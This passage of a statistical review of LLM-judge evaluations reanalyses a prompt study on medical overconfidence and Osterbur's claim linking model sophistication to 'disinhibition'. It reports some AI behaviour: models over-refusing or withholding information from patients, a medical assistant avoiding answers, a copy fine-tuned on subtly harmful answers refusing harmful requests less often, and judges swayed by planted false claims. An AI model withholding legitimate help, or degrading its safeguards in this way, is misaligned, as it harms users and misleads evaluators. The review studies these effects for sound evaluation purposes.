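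The rubric may also have contributed. One passage of the paper defines an unsafe answer as one that neither states uncertainty nor asks for missing information, but another seems to require only one of these failures. If the judges' instructions had the same ambiguity, an answer that admitted uncertainty but didn't ask for the missing information could be rated safe by one judge and unsafe by the other.

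The judges' disagreement also varied by model. The primary judge's rate exceeded Sonnet's by 54 points for Gemini but by only 4.7 for Grok, an example of the model-by-judge interaction. Changing the judge altered the gap between Gemini and Grok by about 49 points, over four times as much as it altered the effect of the prompt. A study comparing these two models instead of the two prompts would have had results that depended far more on the choice of judge.

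### What clinicians counted as unsafe

Three physicians rated answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' labels. In a sample of 120, a majority of the physicians called 6.7% unsafe, while the primary judge flagged 44%. In a second set, two of the physicians could assess 46 answers that the primary judge had flagged and Sonnet had passed. They agreed with Sonnet on all 46.

These samples contained too few unsafe answers to show how many the judge missed. Afrasyab therefore built a third set by choosing prompts and incomplete cases likely to produce unsafe answers, without looking at any judge's labels. The physicians could assess 66 answers and, by majority, called six unsafe. The primary judge flagged all six, a sensitivity of 1.00 (95% CI 0.61 to 1.00), and passed 33 of the other 60, a specificity of 0.55.

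That specificity can't apply to both prompts. A judge with that specificity would flag 45% of safe answers, but this judge flagged only 24.7% of all answers to the evidence prompt. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower for that prompt, so any correction would need separate error rates for each prompt.

The judge's sensitivity to dangerous answers written under the evidence prompt is unknown, because none of the unsafe answers in the third set came from that prompt. Eight answers in the set were called unsafe by at least one physician, and seven of these came from a control prompt that forced the model to commit to an answer.

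The primary judge flagged 64.0% of standard answers to complete diagnostic cases as overconfident, but only 54.5% when test results were missing from cases in the same collection. Complete cases should produce fewer flags, because an answer should count as overconfident only if the evidence doesn't support it. This suggests a further problem, that the judge's flags depended mainly on how definite an answer was.

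### The same headings with different instructions

The evidence prompt makes models write under four headings, including "evidence missing" and "sufficiency judgment". A judge might give answers higher scores for having those headings, regardless of their content. To test this, Afrasyab wrote two control prompts with the same headings but different instructions, and ran all four prompts on 120 cases with each model.

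| Prompt | Headings | Instruction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
| Neutral control | Four | Say whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7% |
| Evidence prompt | Same four | Avoid a definite answer if it isn't sufficient | 22.9% |
| Forced commitment | Same four | Commit to a definite answer | 79.8% |

Answers with identical headings had rates from 22.9% to 79.8%, so the headings alone did not produce the better score. One judge scored every answer, so a threshold that stays constant across prompts can't explain the range either.

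Afrasyab attributes 9.0 points of the reduction to the structure and the other 14.8 to the instruction to hold back. The two parts necessarily add up to the full effect because they are successive differences between the same three rates, so their sum is not evidence for the split. Part of the 9.0 points could also be a reward for the headings. Two rewordings of the evidence prompt, one without headings, provide better evidence. On 80 cases with two of the models, they reduced the rate by 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 for the original.

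A negative result shows most clearly why such a control is useful. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small coding models another try at 40 programming tasks they had found difficult. The models passed the public tests on 10 tasks when the prompt included information about past errors, and on 12 when it kept the same layout but left out the useful content. The experiment therefore gave no sign that the error information helped.

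Control prompts change the whole answer, so they can't isolate what the judge reacts to. It may be reacting to hedging words. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that such words biased the LLM judges of the time but barely affected people, whose accuracy fell from 87.3% to 87.0%.

Chen and colleagues test judges more directly by editing a text and checking that the verdict changes only when the meaning does. Their seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of edits to form, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits to meaning. The judges detected edits that broadened a scientific claim more often than edits that made it more confident, which is worrying for a rubric about overconfidence. Afrasyab could run a similar test on the stored answers by deleting the headings from some and the admissions of uncertainty from others.

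A study can avoid needing a judge by measuring a different outcome. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions, so that any choice was wrong and the model should have abstained. Five models still chose an option on about 70% of these questions, and a prompt encouraging caution lowered that to 48%. The prompt and models differed from Afrasyab's, but the result shows that this kind of instruction can change behaviour.

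### What the caution cost

A model could avoid overconfidence by always asking for more information, but it would then be useless. Afrasyab therefore checked the diagnoses in 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information and a known diagnosis. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, while the share of answers that deferred or declined to diagnose rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

Most of the loss came from Gemini. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude, 10 for Grok and 58 for Gemini. The plain average of these is 19 points, so a pooled loss of 30 is possible only if Gemini supplied between 42% and 50% of the pairs. A single judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the diagnoses, and no clinician checked its work, though it had a known answer for each case, which makes marking easier.

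Models can become more cautious with a smaller loss than this. In the experiment by Handler and colleagues, accuracy on questions that still had a correct option fell by only 1.0 point on average for four of the five models. The fifth, Grok 3, had the largest increase in caution but lost more accuracy. Reducing caution can also involve a trade-off. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that too often avoided answering. A prompt discouraging this made its answers more complete, but potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

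The measured harm from caution can also depend on the judge. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored omission harm, the harm done by withholding information, in cases written both as a patient's question and as a doctor's. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a patient a schedule for coming off a sedative, but gave one to a psychiatrist. On a scale from 0 to 4, omission harm was higher for patients than for doctors by 0.38 under one judge and by 0.22, 0.16 and 0.07 under three others. The intervals for the last two differences included zero. Because the judges scored different samples, Gringras doesn't treat the sizes of these differences as evidence about the judges.

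The pairing in that study was also looser than Afrasyab's, and a paired design controls only for what stays the same within each pair. The two versions in every pair differed in at least one clinical detail, and in 14 of the 22 pairs they had different reference answers.

### How much of the 24.7 points survives?

The direction of the result holds, because the reduction appeared with both judges and, with the primary judge, in every model. Chance variation in the answers is also unlikely to explain the reduction. When Afrasyab generated answers to 40 cases five times with two cheaper models, only 68% of the individual labels were unanimous, but the reduction was always at least 25 points.

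The measured size of the prompt's effect isn't reliable. Sonnet's estimate of 13.1 points is better supported because the clinicians sided with Sonnet, but they rated too few answers to give an estimate of their own. The absolute rates of 49.3% and 24.7% are too high by the clinicians' standard, and the differences between models are even less certain than the effect of the prompt.

The evidence also comes from one author, whose company funded the work, and covers one kind of behaviour. Three physicians rated the disputed answers, but Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings because that physician had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe and repeated nearly the same explanation for most. In the same set, 21 of 90 answers were cut off or otherwise impossible to rate. These were disproportionately answers that both judges had flagged, so the physicians may have seen too few of the worst ones.

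### When researchers compare whole models

Researchers can pair a model's answers under two prompts, but they need a substitute for pairing when they compare groups such as open-weight and closed models, because no model belongs to both. The easiest step is to give every model the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models by estimating an effect for each model and treating the questions as a random sample. This removes differences in question difficulty, but the models still differ in developer, size and release date, which researchers have to handle by matching or adjustment.

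A stronger option, mentioned in section 7, is to fine-tune copies of one model in different ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this with 6,000 medical questions, training one copy on correct answers and the other on subtly harmful ones. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct answers 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful answers 62.3%. The harmful-answer copy's refusal rate was therefore 24.8 points below the original's, but only 16.3 points below that of its matched control, the copy trained on correct answers. The other 8.5 points may be an effect of fine-tuning itself, although with only 35 requests a difference of that size is within the noise.

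Kaplan also measured how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. On questions about whether a model seeks more resources or power than its task needs, two samples from the same model differed by 0.6 points on average. Repeating the harmful training from a different random start lowered acceptable answers by 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 the first time.

Both of those drops were measured with the model's reasoning mode on. With reasoning off, the drop was 43 points. Two groups of models could therefore differ only because one ran with reasoning on and the other with it off.

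Kaplan's comparison relies on the judge having the same biases before and after the change. Afrasyab's results show that this needs checking even when the model stays the same, because the primary judge's false-alarm rate changed with the prompt.

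## How does a reported difference of up to four standard deviations hold up?

Afrasyab collected new data to find out how much of a difference came from the models. Readers of other studies usually have only published figures, but those can be enough to test a claim. In January 2026, Nicholas Osterbur, an independent researcher, reported in *Sophistication-Disinhibition Relationship in Language Models* that more "sophisticated" models are also more "disinhibited", with Cohen's d as high as 4.25.

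LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, automatically rejected Osterbur's study. The study and a shorter version both carry a notice that the forum bars work that relies heavily on language models. Osterbur had disclosed using AI coding assistants throughout. LessWrong doesn't allow first-time writers to submit any AI-written text, so the rejection isn't evidence about whether the numbers are right. The study is useful here because it reports its correlations, spreads and limitations in unusual detail.

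Osterbur tested 45 or 46 models from nine developers in six conditions that varied the context around the prompts. The 13,650 evaluations work out at exactly 50 per model in each condition. Three judges, from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, scored nine behaviours from 1 to 10, and Osterbur averaged their scores. The sophistication score combines depth and authenticity, and the disinhibition score combines transgression, aggression, tribalism and grandiosity. Osterbur then split the models into two groups at the median sophistication score.

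| Claim | Reported range over the six conditions |
|---|---|
| Models form two groups, high and low in sophistication | d = 3.09–4.25 for sophistication |
| The high group is more disinhibited | d = 1.14–2.13 for disinhibition |
| Sophistication and disinhibition rise together across models | r = 0.46–0.72 |

### Two kinds of model or one range?

The largest d values compare the two groups on the score that defined them. Splitting scores at the median gives a d of 2.65 if they are normally distributed and 3.46 if they are uniformly distributed, even though neither distribution contains two types (section 7).

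The top value of 4.25 exceeds both of these figures, but they apply to large samples. By a rough calculation, 95% of samples of 45 models would give a d between 2.1 and 3.3 under a normal distribution, and between 2.7 and 4.3 under a uniform one. All of Osterbur's values fit the uniform case, which suggests that the sophistication scores are spread fairly evenly, not that models come in two kinds. According to Preacher and Rucker (2002), median splits are known to create the false impression that hidden groups exist.

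Osterbur also notes that 35 of the 46 models stayed in the same half in all six conditions. Only about 3% would do so if each condition assigned them at random, so the scores capture lasting differences between models. But they would be just as stable if the models were spread along a continuous range. Eight of the ten models that changed sides were in the middle third. Noise would also produce this pattern, because the models closest to a cutoff are the easiest to push across it. The pattern therefore does not rule out noise, although Osterbur takes it as a sign of "a genuine transitional zone rather than measurement noise".

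Osterbur also mentions a "natural gap" between scores of 5.33 and 5.36. If 45 models covered a range of only two points, neighbouring models would be 0.045 points apart on average, so a gap of 0.03 is not unusual. Osterbur lists a continuum as a possibility, and these figures are consistent with it.

### A quarter of a point on a ten-point scale

The comparison on disinhibition isn't circular in this way, so its d of 1.14 to 2.13 needs a different check. In the baseline condition, the models' disinhibition scores averaged 1.54, barely above the minimum of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.193. That standard deviation covers all the models, whereas d uses the smaller spread within each half. For two groups of equal size, the formula in *Artificial Dichotomization*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, can be rearranged to give

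gap in points = 2 × SD of all models × d / √(d² + 4)

At baseline, this gives 0.19 points for a d of 1.14 and 0.28 for a d of 2.13, or about 2% to 3% of the scale's nine-point range. The table applies both ends of the reported range to every condition.

| Condition | Mean disinhibition | SD across models | Gap if d = 1.14 | Gap if d = 2.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal_steering | 1.33 | 0.081 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
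| telemetryV3 | 1.33 | 0.142 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| baseline | 1.54 | 0.193 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| authority | 1.64 | 0.264 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| reminder | 1.80 | 0.460 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| urgency | 2.38 | 0.842 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Because of the floor effect described in section 2, the same d can correspond to a difference of a tenth of a point in one condition and one point in another.

A small average gap can still matter. A gap of 0.28 points would arise if 7% of one group's responses, or three or four of each model's 50, scored 5 instead of 1 on all four behaviours. It would also arise if every response were slightly blunter. The first pattern would be a safety concern, but the second probably wouldn't.

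Removing an outlier can raise d while shrinking the gap between the groups. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored four to five standard deviations above the regression line in three conditions, which at baseline is roughly 0.6 points. Its benchmark results suggest that it belongs to the high-sophistication group. If d is 1.7 with Gemini included and Gemini is 0.6 points above its group's average, removing it would shrink the gap from about 0.25 to 0.22 points but raise d to about 1.9, because the spread would fall proportionally more than the gap. Osterbur reports that removing outliers raised d by as much as 0.68 and treats this as a sign of robustness, but a larger d after removing a highly disinhibited model is not evidence of a larger difference between the groups.

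In a comparison that Osterbur labels preliminary, average disinhibition rose by 0.84 points from the baseline to the urgency condition. This is the biggest change in points, at least three times the baseline gap between the groups. The same models were tested in both conditions, so their developer and capability can't explain the rise. Yet its standardised size, a Hedges' g of 1.36, is well below 2.13, the top of the range for the groups.

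### The split should have weakened the relationship

Replacing a continuous score with two labels normally weakens its correlation with another score. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues simulated a sample of 50 cases in which a correlation of 0.30 fell to 0.21 after a median split and was no longer significant. For normally distributed scores, a median split multiplies the correlation by 0.798 on average.

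Osterbur's correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 should therefore have fallen to between 0.37 and 0.57. But a d of 1.14 to 2.13 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.50 to 0.73 between disinhibition and the group label. Both ends of this range are higher than those of the original correlations, so the split made the relationship stronger in at least one condition.

Part of the explanation is that sophistication isn't normally distributed. The d values for sophistication itself imply that the group label correlates with the full score at 0.84 to 0.90, so splitting the scores into groups loses less information than it would with a normal distribution. If disinhibition rises linearly with sophistication, the split should multiply the original correlation between them by the same 0.84 to 0.90.

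| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported correlation | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Expected d, normal scores | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| Expected d, allowing for the spread of sophistication scores | 0.84 | 1.72 |
| Reported d | 1.14 | 2.13 |

The reported values are still too high. Noise in the judges' scores doesn't explain the remaining excess, because it weakens d and the correlation almost equally at moderate correlations, according to simulations in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*. Chance could explain it in one or two conditions, since there are only 45 models. Osterbur may also have calculated the two statistics on slightly different sets of models, for example with and without outliers.

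Another possibility favours Osterbur. If disinhibition jumps near the median and is flat on either side, two labels would describe the models better than a straight line. This possible jump is the only hint in the published figures that there are two kinds of model, and a plot with one point per model would show whether it is real. Osterbur has released such plots and the underlying scores.

### Nine scores from one reading

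The judges scored all nine behaviours together, which risks a halo effect. Osterbur acknowledges that this "may be fundamentally skewing results" and that the definitions overlap.

Across models at baseline, the two sophistication scores, depth and authenticity, correlated at 0.96, so they are almost one score. The four disinhibition scores had an average correlation of 0.755 with one another and 0.685 with the sophistication scores. Dividing 0.685 by the geometric mean of the two within-composite averages gives a heterotrait–monotrait ratio of 0.80, just below the 0.85 at which Feuer and colleagues treat two criteria as indistinguishable.

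Some behaviours don't clearly belong to the traits Osterbur assigned them to. Aggression correlated more closely with authenticity (0.81) than with tribalism (0.78) or grandiosity (0.62), which are supposed to be part of the same trait as aggression. Grandiosity correlated more closely with depth (0.73) than with transgression (0.57).

However, high correlations between criteria don't prove halo. In the essay audit, Sunkavalli found that judges' unadjusted scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, and human scores at 0.64, mostly because good writers do well on several criteria at once. Models that differ in capability could produce a similar pattern. Llama 4 Maverick, one of Osterbur's judges, had one of the lowest halo values in that audit (0.16, in a range from 0.15 to 0.49), though it was scoring essays with a different rubric.

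The correlation between sophistication and disinhibition scores is both the main finding and the main symptom of a halo effect. The scores should correlate if these are distinct traits that rise together, but also if the judges raise every score when a response is vivid and confident. The increase wouldn't need to be large. If the two groups were two points apart in sophistication, and each point raised the disinhibition score by 0.1, the disinhibition gap would grow by 0.2 points, which is about the whole difference at the lower end of the baseline estimate.

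Holding authenticity constant changes the published correlation of depth with transgression from 0.65 to −0.60, and with aggression from 0.69 to −0.55. The correlation with grandiosity stays positive, at 0.43. So among models that seem equally authentic, the deeper ones are less transgressive and aggressive. This result is fragile, because only 7% of the variation in depth remains after the adjustment. But it suggests that the link depends on whatever the judges took authenticity to be, and that "sophistication" is a misleading name for it. A frank, personal style might score high on authenticity and also look aggressive.

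### What the judges agreed on

Osterbur reports an overall intraclass correlation of 0.843 and describes it as good reliability. This figure applies to the average of three judges' scores. The formulas in section 3 give a corresponding value of about 0.64 for a single judge.

The coefficient also measures agreement about responses, so it can't show whether the three judges find the same gap between the two groups of models. Some of the prompts were designed to elicit particular behaviours, and responses to those should differ sharply from the rest, which makes agreement easier. It is unclear why Osterbur calculated the coefficient from 10,565 baseline evaluations, when 45 models with 50 responses each make only 2,250.

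For the four disinhibition behaviours, judges were within one point of each other 84% to 96% of the time. With average scores so close to 1, judges who could barely tell responses apart would agree this closely nearly as often. One point is also about four times the baseline gap. On depth and authenticity, where scores had more room to vary, judges were within one point only about 62% of the time.

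A potentially more serious problem is that the judges "are given the claims being made". Osterbur lists this as a limitation but doesn't specify which claims. If the prompt told judges that sophisticated models tend to be disinhibited, a judge that rated a response as deep might be more likely to rate it as aggressive too.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how judges react to claims in their instructions. The judges could use tools to inspect an AI agent's work before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. A false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In a related test, telling the judge that an error was present had far more effect than asking it to check for one, and naming a source without making a claim had no more effect than a placebo note of the same length. Osterbur's prompt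 would therefore probably do little harm if it only listed behaviours to score, but it might do a lot if it stated the expected result. A general hypothesis would probably have a weaker effect than Brown and colleagues' notes, which concerned the specific case under review.

Human assessors have the same weakness. A review of medical trials, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, cites one study in which assessors who knew who had received the treatment reported effects 0.2 standard deviations larger. This bias is larger than it looks beside a d of 1.14, because it is a fraction of the variation between patients, not of the much smaller variation between model averages. If scores for single responses had a standard deviation of one point, a bias of 0.2 standard deviations would be 0.2 points, enough to produce the gap at the lower end of the baseline range.

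### Evidence from outside the judges

Osterbur compared sophistication scores with two benchmarks that don't depend on these judges. The scores correlated at 0.88 with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.80 with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The p-value for ARC-AGI implies that only about 16 models had scores on it, so the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.93. These results are good evidence that the sophistication score tracks capability.

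Osterbur also argues that judge bias would have made these correlations weak. That doesn't follow, because a judge could rank models perfectly by capability and still inflate the disinhibition scores of models that seem more capable.

A better argument comes from the study's summary, which reports that disinhibition "also correlates significantly" at 0.60 to 0.71, apparently with the same two benchmarks. If so, part of the main finding holds without the judges' sophistication scores. If capability were related to disinhibition only through sophistication, then even with the highest reported correlation between sophistication and disinhibition, 0.72, we would expect disinhibition to correlate at about 0.72 × 0.88 = 0.63 with GPQA and 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.58 with ARC-AGI. The reported values are about as high or higher, so scoring both traits in one call can't fully explain the relationship.

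It is still unclear what the disinhibition score measures. Osterbur first noticed that newer models were less formal and hedged less. If the judges treat plain speaking as mild aggression, capable models will get higher scores in any comparison, including one with GPQA scores. The study doesn't test the disinhibition score against human ratings or any other outside measure of aggression or transgression.

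The other supporting results narrow the possibilities a little:

- The correlation was positive in all six conditions, so it isn't a quirk of one context. But the models, judges and rubric were the same each time, and so were any errors they share.
- At baseline, leaving out the prompts designed to elicit the behaviours raised the correlation by 0.076 and lowered d by 0.09. The effect doesn't depend on those prompts, at least in that condition.
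- The relationship was positive within each of the five developers with at least three models, and significant for three of them. A house style can't fully explain it, though newer models from one developer may still share a tone that older ones lack.

Osterbur formed the hypotheses after looking at charts of the same models' scores, so the p-values have the problem described at the end of section 7. The 45 models also include closely related versions, such as Claude Opus 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, so they count as fewer than 45 independent cases.

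Osterbur concludes that OpenAI is "actively suppressing" disinhibition, and the scores partly support this. OpenAI's models were less disinhibited than their sophistication predicted in all six conditions, by 0.17 points on average. The urgency condition accounts for more than half of the combined shortfall, but relative to the spread of scores the shortfall was fairly steady, between 0.3 and 0.65 standard deviations. Differences between developers were significant in four of the six conditions. Favouritism by the judges is an unlikely cause because none of them came from OpenAI. But scores alone can't show what a developer intended or how it trained its models.

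### Which analyses would settle it?

Several tests need only the existing scores. The simplest is to report the gap in points for each condition and judge, with the share of responses that score 5 or more. Another is to correlate one judge's sophistication scores with a different judge's disinhibition scores. Three judges allow six such pairings, and each removes any halo effect peculiar to a single judge. If the correlation falls much further than expected from the judges' unreliability, the halo effect accounted for a large part of it.

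Osterbur could also correlate authenticity with aggression across the 50 responses from each model, as suggested in section 4. A correlation as high as the one between models would suggest that the judges don't separate the two behaviours, or that the definitions overlap. Resampling whole developers instead of individual models would show how much the result depends on a few model families.

Collecting new scores would test the rubric and the prompt. Judges could rescore the 2,250 baseline responses one behaviour at a time, using a prompt that doesn't mention the hypothesis. With three judges and the six behaviours in the two composites, this would take 40,500 calls. Rewriting some responses to be blunter or more hedged, with the same content, would show whether tone alone changes the disinhibition score.

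People who don't know which model wrote each response should then rate a sample from both groups, ideally starting with the urgency condition. If judge and human scores differ as widely as in Petrova and Burden's check, it would take about 355 rated responses per group to estimate the difference in judge error between the groups to within 0.1 points, the precision needed for a baseline gap of 0.19 to 0.28. The gap under urgency is larger, so a margin of 0.4 points would be enough, which requires only about 22 responses per group. Clustering by model would raise both sample sizes somewhat.

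The last test requires models released since January 2026. Osterbur could fix the rubric, judges and prompts in advance, predict each model's disinhibition from its GPQA score, and then collect the responses. If the true correlation is 0.46, about 35 independent new models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. 13 models would be enough if the correlation is 0.72.
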